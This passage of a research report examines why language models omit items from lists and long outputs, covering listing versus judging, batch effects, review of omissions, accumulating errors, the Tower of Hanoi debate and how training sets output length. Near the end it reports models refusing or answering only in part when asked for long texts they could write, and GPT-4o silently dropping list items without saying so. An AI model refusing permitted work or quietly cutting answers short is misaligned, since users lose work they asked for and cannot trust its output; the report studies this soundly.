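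Labeling every word may help because the model can then decide on one word at a time. In a free list, going from the third word straight to the ninth means rejecting the five in between without writing anything, within the fixed amount of computation that produces the next token. Labeling also forces a decision on every word, so the improvement would appear whether the model had been unable to check every word or just tended not to.

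In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) studied tasks with several correct labels. They found that a model writing several labels in a row tends to suppress all but one at each step. The probabilities at any one step are therefore a poor guide to which other labels the model would accept if asked about them directly. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both strengthened this tendency, so training affects how a model writes lists even when it doesn't make them shorter.

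One-pass listing can work well when the items are easy to recognise. Without test-time reasoning, Qwen3-8B listed every one of Shan and colleagues' scattered city records once, in order and with the right total, on 297 of 300 inputs. Gemma-4-E4B did so on 229. Neither model had to test the records against a condition. Filtering seems harder because the model has to judge each item while writing the list.

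### A program or written reasoning

Chen and colleagues also asked the three smaller models to write a short Python function that returns true for qualifying words, then ran the functions on the 15 words. All of the functions ran without errors, and they reached an F1 of 0.999 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.978 for the 7B model. The 3B model could state the rule almost perfectly in code, although its own lists scored 0.26.

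This shows that the models understood the request. It is weaker evidence about whether they could have applied the rule themselves, because the computer did all the checking. Writing the function was also easy, since the prompt already stated the condition. When a condition can be put into code, such as whether an invoice is more than 30 days overdue, asking for a program is much safer than asking for a list. But no short program can reliably recognise refund requests in customer messages.

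Test-time reasoning helps with a wider range of conditions. On 120 of the word tasks, low-effort reasoning raised the F1 of GPT-5.1's lists from 0.67 to 0.98 and that of Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.88 to 0.96. Their judgements, also with reasoning, scored 0.98 and nearly 1.00, so the gap between listing and judging closed for GPT-5.1 and almost closed for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models used their reasoning to apply the rule to each word in turn, which would make their one-pass listing a form of pointwise judging.

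Reasoning helped less consistently when there was no simple rule to apply. In another part of the study, models wrote test suites, programs that check whether other programs are correct. A good suite accepts every correct solution to a problem, so it defines a set without listing its members. With reasoning, the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's suites rose from 0.65 to 0.86, while GPT-5.1's suites did not improve. The suites wrongly rejected solutions mainly because the models had miscalculated the correct output or added their own requirements, so these errors are at most distantly related to skipping items in a list.

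### How the rest of the batch affects a judgement

Asking about every item separately is expensive, so people often put many items into one prompt and request a verdict on each. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* suggests that this lowers a large model's accuracy only slightly, but the verdict on one item may still depend on the other items in the prompt.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether models judge an item differently when the other items in its batch change. Five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether social media comments were harmful, graded students' short answers, and rated product reviews, with 2,000 items per task. When the researchers sorted the same items into new random batches of 25, 11% to 22% of the harm and grading decisions changed. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than when they only reworded the instruction or renamed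 the items. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6% to 15% of decisions changed.

Overall accuracy barely changed, because some decisions went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A user who checked only the accuracy of the whole batch would not notice that many individual decisions depended on the other items. On the review ratings, which were easy for the models, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed.

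A small influence on a model's underlying score for an item can change many yes-or-no decisions. Xie and Alanwar assume that these scores follow a normal distribution and that the model says yes above a cutoff. If the batch accounts for a share D of the variation in the scores and the cutoff is at the median, the chance that two random batches lead to different decisions on an item is

P(different decisions) = arccos(1 − D) / π

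With D = 0.01, 4.5% of decisions differ, and with D = 0.10, 14.4% do. The decisions that differ are about items near the cutoff. In the refund example, a customer who complains about a charge without clearly asking for the money back might be on the list in one run and missing in the next.

Both the other texts in a batch and the model's own earlier verdicts affected its decisions. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7% to 23% of decisions changed, and when they replaced the other texts, 9% to 26% did. The first item in a batch was the most stable, presumably because the model had not yet given any verdicts. Repeating the batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict still left more than half of the changes. They therefore recommend one item per prompt for ambiguous cases, with the shared instructions stored so the model doesn't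 have to reprocess them each time.

*When Memory Lies* (2026) measured how batch size affected GPT-4o's recall when it searched an agent's 64-entry memory for out-of-date entries.

| Entries per call | Calls | Recall | Precision | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.892 | 18,700 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.990 | 0.871 | 5,200 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.984 | 0.856 | 3,100 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.955 | 0.812 | 2,200 |

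With 20 entries per call, the model missed 4.5% of the out-of-date entries, nine times as many as with one entry per call. Batches of ten were a reasonable compromise, since the model missed 1.6% and used a sixth as many tokens as with single entries. The paper attributes the extra misses to attention dilution but did not test that explanation. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may handle larger batches equally well.

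### Why review misses omissions

An obvious remedy is to have a model check the finished list. Chen and colleagues tested this on a different task, listing the English words that can express a given meaning. They took the correct list from WordNet, a dictionary database, and either added two wrong words or removed two correct ones. A model then had to say which words to remove and which to add. They repeated the test with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, on both these synonyms and the 15-word lists.

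| Reviewer and task | Planted extra words caught | Planted omissions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, synonyms | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, synonyms | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, synonyms | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1, synonyms | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, 15-word lists | 94% | 64% |

The larger models recovered more omissions partly because they suggested more words overall. When the list was already correct, Qwen2.5-72B proposed 5.5 additions on average, compared with 1.1 for the 7B model. GPT-5.1 proposed additions to 84% of the correct synonym lists and 54% of the correct 15-word lists.

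Chen and colleagues subtract these false alarms from the detection rates. On the 15-word lists, this leaves 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 for omissions, though the 9 is not clearly different from zero. The correction is probably too harsh on omissions. On the synonyms, it gives −27 points for omissions, which would mean that removing words from a list made GPT-5.1 less likely to notice a gap. A more likely explanation is that any added word could count as a false alarm, while only the particular missing word counted as a success. The raw detection rates are still higher for extra words than for omissions on every line of the table.

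The difference also has a logical cause: a wrong word is already on the list, but the reviewer has to think of a missing synonym before checking it. Chen and colleagues show that even a reviewer with perfect judgement cannot confirm that a list is complete unless it considers every possible candidate or knows how many items the list should contain. A review that only removes words can raise precision but cannot raise recall.

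This argument is much weaker when the prompt contains the candidates. A reviewer of a 15-word task, or of 100 customer messages, can judge every item left off the list. GPT-5.1's prompt included all 15 words, but it still missed more than a third of the planted omissions, which suggests that it did not check the words systematically.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a similar result for clinical notes. A model scored pairs of notes from doctors' consultations, with the transcript available. One note in each pair was correct and the other had a single error. Across eight ways of asking, the model ranked the correct note higher in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

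On a subset of the pairs with omissions, one standard prompt scored 57%. The score rose to 63% when the model was given a list of facts from the transcript, to 67% when it could reason at length without the list, and to 79% when it had to say whether each fact was present or absent. The list helped only a little until the model had to judge each fact separately. The best practical method found only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6% of the correct ones. The study cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

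Chen and colleagues also tried to have the Qwen models repair their own lists. Each model wrote ten lists with some randomness, then judged every word in them. The repaired lists scored no better than a single list for three of the four models and only slightly better for the fourth. The caption of the results table assigns this experiment to the 15-word lists, but the scores match the synonym task. The ten lists together never contained more than 55% of the correct synonyms, and the models were bad at judging their own borderline suggestions. The failure therefore applies to lists written from memory. When the candidates are in the prompt, judging them one by one repairs the list, and it brought the 72B model's recall to 98%.

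### Whether training taught the models to list less

The gap between judging and listing could come from post-training, if it rewards short answers. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training, using the same plain prompt with three worked examples. The base model listed 8.5 words on average and the post-trained model 6.8, while the correct answers averaged 4.9. Their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.384 and 0.382, and both versions were better at judging words than at listing them.

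Post-training therefore did not create the gap in this model, but it may have somewhat changed the mix of errors. If two lists have the same F1, the shorter one contains fewer correct words. A rough calculation from the averages gives about 2.6 correct words per list before post-training and 2.2 after. So the post-trained model probably included far fewer wrong words and omitted slightly more correct ones, although Chen and colleagues did not report recall for this comparison.

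The wording of the request also affected the results. Qwen2.5-14B's F1 score ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 across four versions of the listing prompt, all using the same procedure. Better wording alone could therefore remove part of its shortfall under the standard prompt, so that part was not due to a strict capability limit. Even with the best wording, its F1 score was 0.19 lower than when it judged items one by one.

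These results rule out the simplest version of each explanation. The models understood the conditions, and on the number lists they recognised nearly every item, so any capability limit must lie in writing the list in one pass. The 72B model avoided most of that limit by labelling every word, and GPT-5.1 did so by reasoning first. A habit of keeping answers short would produce lists that are too short but mostly correct, but the 7B model's lists were too long and contained many wrong words.

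The experiments provide little evidence about the best current models in normal use, when they can reason before answering. Even with reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.8's listing score was only 0.08 below its judging score on words and 0.14 below on numbers, and GPT-5.1's gap on numbers was 0.04. The complete answers also never had more than 13 words, so leaving some out would have barely shortened the output, and the experiments would not have revealed a habit of cutting long answers short.

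## Errors that build up over a long output

A model has few chances to go wrong on a 15-word list, but on longer lists even a small chance of error on each item makes a perfect answer unlikely. If a model gets each item right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and 100 items, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Another 37% of answers would contain exactly one error and 26% two or more, for an average of one error per answer.

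If a model handles each item correctly with probability p, half of its answers will be perfect at a list length of about 0.69 / (1 − p). That is 69 items at 99% accuracy per item and 693 at 99.9%, so a tenfold cut in the error rate lets a model handle lists ten times as long with the same chance of a perfect answer.

This arithmetic cannot explain why recall falls as lists get longer, as it does on IFScale, because a model that misses 1% of the items on a short list would also miss 1% of the items on a long one.

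The formula also treats each error as having no effect on later output. This is roughly true of a plain list, where missing a refund request usually leaves out only that item. But when each step builds on the one before, a single mistake can make every later step wrong.

### Noise that grows with the task

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that pⁿ fits real error rates poorly on long, repetitive tasks and proposed a formula with two adjustable numbers. They compare the model with an ideal one that attends to exactly the right tokens at every step. The real model also attends slightly to irrelevant tokens, which adds small errors to the internal vector from which it picks the next token. The model still picks the right token until the total error passes a threshold, and then it picks a wrong one.

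The formula rests on four assumptions:

1. On a given task, the model behaves like a small network that differs only slightly from one that never makes mistakes.
2. It writes a wrong token whenever the length of the error vector passes a fixed threshold.
3. The largest error vector in an answer has q independent components, each following a normal distribution centred on zero.
4. The typical size of these components grows in proportion to the length of the task, c.

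The fourth assumption holds if the errors point in similar directions. The model processes every token with the same slightly faulty attention settings, so its errors can add up instead of cancelling out. Accuracy is then the probability that the error stays below the threshold:

accuracy = P(X < q / (r c²))

Here r is a noise rate, q represents how many kinds of wrong token compete with the right one, and X is the sum of the squares of q standard normal variables. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case, with r = 0.0001, to a pⁿ curve that has the same accuracy at 100 items.

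| Length | Independent errors (pⁿ) | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

As noise accumulates, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a while and then drops quickly, so a sudden drop is not by itself a sign that the model stopped attempting the task.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with test-time reasoning. The tasks included arithmetic, chained calculations, the Tower of Hanoi, and writing a list of digits in reverse. One can use their fitted values to calculate the length at which each model would give a perfect answer half the time.

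| Task | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | about 70 digits | about 65 digits | about 170 digits |
| Tower of Hanoi | about 40 moves | about 70 moves | about 130 moves |

List reversal is the closest of these tasks to plain copying, and the models wrote each digit on its own numbered line. Even so, two of the three models would fail on half of lists with around 70 digits. The scoring accepted only perfect answers, so these figures don't show whether the models left out digits or wrote wrong ones.

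The formula fitted most of the results well, but it did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, where errors varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths, which would violate the first assumption. When they prescribed a step-by-step method and avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted.

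A good fit doesn't prove that faulty attention is the cause. Raju and Netrapalli did not examine any model's internals, and any other process in which small errors build up to a threshold could produce a similar curve. The data fit equally well if we assume that the errors partly cancel out and so grow with the square root of the length. The number q, which is meant to count the kinds of wrong token, is also hard to interpret in some cases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on step-by-step addition, its fitted value was 0.56, which is less than one.

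An experiment with multiplication gives more direct support. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labeled every digit with its place. According to the fitted values, the length at which half the answers were right rose from about 8 digits to about 17. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only about 12 with the ordinary prompt. The labels may have helped attention find the right digit, as numbering might in a list of messages. But the new prompt also made the model write out more intermediate steps, which could account for some of the gain.

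If noise accumulates in this way, the resulting errors reflect a capability limit under the given procedure rather than an attempt to shorten the answer. Raju and Netrapalli discarded only about 1% of answers because their program couldn't read them, so open refusals must have been rare. But an answer that ended early in the correct format would have counted as an ordinary error.

### Methods that work only at familiar lengths

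A model can also fail on a long list because it never learned a method that works at that length. Suppose it trains on copying lists of up to 20 items. It might learn a separate rule for each position, such as "after the sixth item, copy the seventh", or it might learn to find the item it just wrote and copy the next one. Both methods give perfect results in training, but the first has no rule for item 21.

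The best-known theory of length generalization comes from *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can easily learn. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short examples will tend to handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Training tends to find simple solutions, and in such cases the simple solution also works at every length.

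Copying illustrates the theory. Small models trained on sequences without repeated tokens could copy longer sequences, but models trained on sequences with repetitions could not. This is consistent with the way a repeated entry can make an induction head continue from the wrong occurrence. The theory remains a conjecture, and its main evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task.

It is harder to apply to commercial models, whose training includes lists of many lengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro's erratic addition results might come from a method that changes with length, but most of the tests in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* showed no collapse on long sequences.

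If errors come from accumulating noise, accuracy should decline smoothly as lists get longer, and where it declines should depend on how precisely the model attends. If the model has instead learned a method that works only at familiar lengths, it should fail soon after lists exceed the longest training examples, and training on longer examples should move that point. Sileo's results fit the second explanation better, since fine-tuning on short lists did not help on longer ones. Splitting a list into short parts should help in either case.

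### The claim of reasoning collapse

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test of these explanations because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves to list. Most of the debate goes back to *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple researchers published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts per puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens.

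The models failed beyond seven or eight disks, and they reasoned less as they approached this point, although they had plenty of tokens left. The decline in reasoning was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. The researchers concluded that the models faced a fundamental limit on reasoning.

Two further tests ruled out simple explanations. The researchers put the complete solving method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers also had DeepSeek R1 always choose the most probable token, in case random choices were causing the errors. It failed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine.

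With eight disks, the first error came surprisingly early, around move 40 of 255 (or 50, according to another passage of the paper). The first 63 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution are the solution for six disks, and the models solved puzzles with about 100 moves more than half the time. They seem to have failed on moves they usually got right in a smaller puzzle. Claude showed a similar pattern with larger puzzles, making its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

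Neither a constant error rate per move nor noise that depends only on the moves already written can explain this. The size of the whole puzzle must affect the answer from early on. A larger puzzle may be harder to plan, or its longer reasoning may add noise before the model writes its first move. The model may also plan less thoroughly when it predicts a long answer. The drop in reasoning fits this last explanation, but a model might also stop reasoning because it is making no progress.

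### Whether the models chose to stop

Lawsen argued that the models had worked out the solution but deliberately abbreviated it. The abbreviated answer Lawsen quoted doesn't show how often this happened in Apple's tests. Apple excluded answers that didn't follow the requested format, which may have removed some openly abbreviated ones, but the early errors remain unexplained.

The models also had enough room by Lawsen's own figures. At about 10 tokens per move, the answer for eight disks takes some 2,600 tokens, and 64,000 tokens would be enough for 12 disks. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen had assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at each stage of their reasoning, which would have used up the budget at seven or eight disks. Lawsen withdrew this assumption after readers objected, and argued instead that the models stop before they reach their real limit.

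Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Almost all the programs were correct, and they took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The models could therefore write the method as code, but this doesn't show that they could carry it out move by move. Apple's researchers had already found that supplying the method made no difference. Lawsen also ran too few trials for reliable figures.

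Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's joke paper. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen explaining that it was meant as "obvious satire" but that readers could not tell it from serious papers. One of the joke paper's criticisms was still correct, because another of Apple's puzzles, about crossing a river in a small boat, had no solution at the larger sizes. Apple's researchers removed those cases from their revised paper.

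Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also argue that features of the experiment distorted the result. They call the failure an "agentic gap" because the models had to work without tools. Apple's researchers reply that they wanted to measure what a model can do by itself. If someone needs a complete list, it is sensible to let the model use a program, but only a test without tools can show whether the model can write the list itself.

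### Asking for fewer moves at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro does better when asked for a few moves at a time, which should help if models fail because they tend to avoid long answers. The test used puzzles of three to ten disks, with ten trials for each setting, and each request started from the position the previous answer had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of the answer cannot be the whole explanation.

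The model again used fewer tokens per request on puzzles it couldn't solve. The researchers interpret this as the model recognising that the task is beyond it. They point out that the total number of tokens is a poor guide here, because a run that fails on the first request uses few tokens.

When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, struggling from four disks onwards. They still used many tokens, and in most trials they made legal moves back and forth without ever reaching the solution. This behavior is inconsistent with the model saving effort.

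Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, found similar loops. They first asked the models for complete solutions with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached this limit, but the models still failed as the number of disks approached eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 then made one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported each new position.

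The models did worse with this help, failing on smaller puzzles than before. They often returned to earlier positions, and with eight disks they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. They could have ended the game at any time, which would have taken less effort than looping, so the loops suggest that they could not find the way forward. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

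*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) used only puzzles whose solutions fit within each model's output limit, so lack of space could not explain the failures. On the Tower of Hanoi, most open models did well with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more, even though six disks take only 63 moves. With seven disks, which take 127 moves, reasoning models made their first mistake at move 89, compared with move 23 for other models. When the reasoning models tried to correct their mistakes, they usually introduced new ones.

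These experiments make a simple policy of saving output unlikely as the main cause. They don't rule out a policy of reasoning too little, because none of them rewarded a model for reasoning longer at the point where it would normally stop. Srivastava and colleagues did vary how much models could reason. On their hardest group of tasks, which included the Tower of Hanoi, more reasoning raised the accuracy of weak models by 24 to 44 points but that of o3 by less than 4, so a larger budget was not enough for o3.

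### A million moves in separate calls

For their million-move solution of November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used the small model GPT-4.1 mini and made a separate call for each move. Each call included the rules, a solving method, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next call.

No model is reliable enough to do this a million times without a check. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would be expected to make over 1,000 mistakes. This is why the system used voting. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the model gives the right answer with probability p, and there is one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing all s steps is

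P(all correct) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, gives 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

They also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than 700 tokens had an error rate of around 10%, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In this setting, a long answer usually meant that the model had become confused.

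Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two test runs on 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both, but one step in the full solution needed 18 rounds of votes. Voting may work less well on list tasks, since Chen and colleagues' models tended to skip some of the same words each time. Voting on their lists would have left out more correct words than merging them did, because a vote would drop any word that most lists omit.

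The error rate for a single move hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. In the earlier study *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, however, a model that had to produce only a few moves at a time still did worse on larger puzzles. The most likely reason for the difference is that the earlier study reused Apple's standard prompts, which explain the rules but not how to solve the puzzle. Without a method, a model that starts in the middle has to work out which part of the solution it has reached, and this becomes harder with more disks.

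The method alone did not help in Apple's test, where the models had to write the entire solution in one answer, and short requests alone did not help in the later study. With both the method and short requests, GPT-4.1 mini could make moves with almost no errors. At 1 mistake in 1,000 moves, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time even without voting. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different models and prompts, but it suggests that the difficulty lies in working out the next step while keeping track of a long history.

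A small model could therefore make each move correctly, but one long answer with no checks along the way was a poor way to combine them. The equivalent in the refund task is to judge each message separately, which is easier than the Tower of Hanoi because no judgement depends on an earlier one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that tasks would benefit less if they don't divide into small steps or if nobody knows a method in advance.

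### The puzzle in 2026

*LEAD* (2026) also uses the Tower of Hanoi. It gives models the best strategy and compares solving the puzzle in one long context with making each move in isolation. The model has to write the position after every move, so researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or chose the right one and recorded the position incorrectly. The same distinction would be useful for lists, where a model may misjudge a message or lose its place.

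*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer commercial models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. As its title indicates, it still finds limits that depend on complexity. But those two models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and the newer models that Arize tested could fit thousands of required words into a report, so the failures at eight disks in 2025 are a poor guide to where the best current models would fail.

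## How training sets the length at which a model stops

Even a model that has made no other mistakes leaves items out if it stops too early. It first learns when to write the stop token from example answers, and later from people's preferences and from rewards or penalties for length.

### Learning to stop from example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to stop at the last position of an example answer and to continue at every earlier one, so every position affects when it stops.

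Suppose that the model could see only how many items it had written. Its best prediction would then be the share of examples that ended at that point, among those that had got that far:

P(stop after item k) = examples that end after item k / examples with at least k items

If 400 example lists have at least 20 items and 100 of those end at exactly 20, the model learns a 25% chance of stopping after item 20. If the longest example has 30 items, the same calculation gives a 100% chance of stopping after item 30, and the model has no examples of longer lists to learn from.

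A real model also receives the request, so it can learn to stop after processing the last line of the input. But if no training example had more than 30 items, a model that stops at the end of the input would make the same predictions in training as one that stops there or after 30 items, whichever comes first. The two would differ only on longer lists.

The stop token is a tiny part of what a model learns in training. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) tried to make a small reasoning model stop sooner by training it on shorter examples. The tokens that end the reasoning and commit to an answer made up about 0.34% of the training error, and the length of the reasoning didn't change. Giving those tokens extra weight changed the length but made the model less accurate. Long examples may have more influence, because nearly every token in them trains the model to continue.

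### The LongWriter experiment

The best-known evidence that example answers set a maximum length comes from *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2024), which asked eight models for articles of 1,000 to 30,000 words. All eight levelled off at about 2,000 words, although their output limits allowed more. On requests for more than 10,000 words, the average answer got shorter because the models refused more often.

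To find the cause, Bai and colleagues took a base model, GLM-4-9B, and about 180,000 example conversations. They made three training sets, each with a different cap on answer length, by removing every example whose answer exceeded the cap. They then trained one model on each set.

| Longest answer in training | Examples kept | Longest answers from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
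| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two training sets differ by only about 1.9% of the examples, or some 3,400 conversations, yet the model's maximum length doubled. It is hard to attribute this to anything other than the long answers. But when the researchers removed those answers, they also removed the requests that went with them. The models may therefore have learned a maximum length, or they may never have learned that a request for 2,000 words calls for 2,000 words.

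Bai and colleagues then added long examples. They had GPT-4o plan each text, with a word count for every paragraph, and write it one paragraph at a time with everything written so far in the prompt. This gave them 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words, which they mixed with the 180,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on the mixture could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. For requests of 4,000 words or more, the score for matching the requested length rose from 0 to 80.3 out of 100. Fewer than 100 of the examples had 20,000 words or more, so the new limit was again close to the length above which examples were scarce.

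If developers average the training error within each answer before averaging across answers, each token in a 4,000-token answer counts a twentieth as much as a token in a 200-token answer. Bai and colleagues got worse results on long outputs this way, so they averaged over all tokens instead.

Another of their experiments shows that long examples are not always enough. They took 6,000 texts of similar length from the kind of data used in pretraining and had a model invent an instruction for each. A model trained on these pairs still scored 0 on requests for 4,000 words or more. Bai and colleagues blame messy source texts and instructions that did not resemble real requests. A model's maximum therefore depends on both the length of its training examples and whether it learns which requests call for a long answer.

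### Unused ability or missing skill

The capped models in this experiment stopped early because their training examples did, not because they were rewarded for brevity. This is the in-between case described at the start of the report, and it leaves open whether the models could have continued.

GPT-4o helped make the examples, and its output suggests that it could have written much more than it did in a single answer. In one answer it wrote at most about 2,000 words. Over separate calls, with a plan and its earlier text in the prompt, it continued to around 20,000, and its average quality score hardly changed. It could therefore write the later parts of a long text, but this doesn't prove that it could have done so in one answer, because the plan and the separate calls changed the procedure.

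Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, asked how little training it takes to remove the limit. They found that 70.9% of the requests in the LongWriter examples did not state a length, and that many of the remaining answers missed the requested length by a wide margin. They discarded both kinds and used the remaining 666 examples to train Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training.

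| Training | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 85.9 |
| 6,000 unfiltered long examples, 6,000 ordinary ones | 52.8 | 80.0 |
| 666 filtered long examples | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| 666 filtered long examples, about 13,000 ordinary ones | 75.6 | 83.4 |

The 666 examples probably changed when the model ends an answer rather than teaching it to write, which would make this a case of elicitation. The loss of quality casts some doubt on this, because if training had only brought out an existing ability, the model should write as well as before.

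For articles, then, the old 2,000-word limit looks mostly like a habit. The evidence is weaker for lists, because a model can lengthen an article with almost any relevant sentence but can lengthen a list of refund requests only by finding the next one. The limit was also too high to explain most of the omissions in this report, since copying 40 refund requests of 30 words each takes only 1,200 words. It would matter for longer jobs, such as translating 500 table rows of ten words each, which takes about 5,000 words.

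### Output lengths since 2024

The 2,000-word limit no longer applies. By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to make models write far longer reasoning. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one practical problem, that a few extremely long answers hold up the training of all the others, and solves it by generating the answers in short segments.

Models can also learn to write long texts without long examples. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to write very long texts by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for length control, writing quality and structure. The resulting model did better on long writing tasks than models trained on long examples.

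*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words, or characters for Chinese texts. When asked for 8,192 English words, GLM-4-9B's standard chat version fell 74% short on average, writing about 2,100, which confirms the old limit. The LongWriter version fell only 31% short. But when asked for 1,024 words, the LongWriter version wrote 74% too many, while the standard one fell 8% short. The long training examples seem to have done more to lengthen answers in general than to teach the model to judge length.

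Zhang and colleagues also asked each model for as much text as its developer said it could produce, up to 32,768 words. Seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the requested length in at least a tenth of their answers. Only two, both Qwen models, did so in at least a quarter.

By 2026, the best models could write far more than 2,000 words in one answer. In Arize's test, GPT-5.5 wrote reports that contained almost all of 5,000 required words. Public training data may have changed less. According to *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026), most standard fine-tuning datasets consist mainly of sequences under 4,000 tokens. However, the paper relies on a 2024 source, and the leading companies do not publish their training data.

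### Refusing, or answering in part

Some models in the LIFEBENCH tests did not attempt the full length. The researchers call this "lazy" behaviour and distinguish two kinds. In a direct refusal, the model declines and writes almost nothing. In a refusal with an attempt, it writes that the full text is impossible, then produces a part or an outline. For example, o1-mini began one answer by writing that an 8,192-word piece "exceeds the capacity of a single response", then offered to continue the story in instalments.

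Models almost never gave partial answers or refused when asked for up to 1,024 words. A few wrote partial answers at 2,048 words, and at 4,096 words the combined rate of partial answers and refusals was still below 5% for most models. At 8,192 words, the rate averaged more than 10% and was close to 50% for o1-mini, which mostly wrote partial answers, and o3-mini, which mostly refused. The Llama models did both least often.

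A program found these answers by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "platform limitations". It counted answers of fewer than 100 words as direct refusals and the rest as refusals with an attempt. It could wrongly count a complete story as a refusal because a character apologises. Some of the objections were also reasonable. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked for a Chinese summary of a press briefing in 8,192 characters, replied that a summary should be shorter.

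The results for o3-mini are the best evidence here for a learned policy. o3-mini refused about half of the longest requests, but it followed length instructions better than any other model tested, scoring 75.4 out of 100 overall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it did not lack the ability, and suspect that the refusals are an unintended effect of safety training. However, they also saw refusals in a base model, so some of this behaviour may come from pretraining text.

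The models that tried instead of refusing still had trouble with long texts. None consistently scored above 40 on requests for 4,096 words or more. The scoring is strict, though. An answer that is too short by a fraction s gets 100 × e^(−5s), so one that is 18% too short gets only about 40.

A search for phrases that announce an early stop won't find answers that end early without comment. In Ma and Liu's test, for example, GPT-4o listed five items instead of eight and did not mention the omission. Their automatic coverage score, which looked for expected concepts, was still 0.90 out of 1 for that list, so it barely reflected the three missing items. When asked for a 1,000-word essay, DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote 130 words, and 712 when told to be exhaustive.

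Ma and Liu conclude that models can write more but choose not to. The essays support the claim that models can write more, although Ma and Liu used only three prompts and changed the randomness along with the instruction. For the list, they do not report how many items GPT-4o gave when instructed to be exhaustive, so we cannot tell whether the instruction brought back the three missing items.

### Preferences for long and short answers

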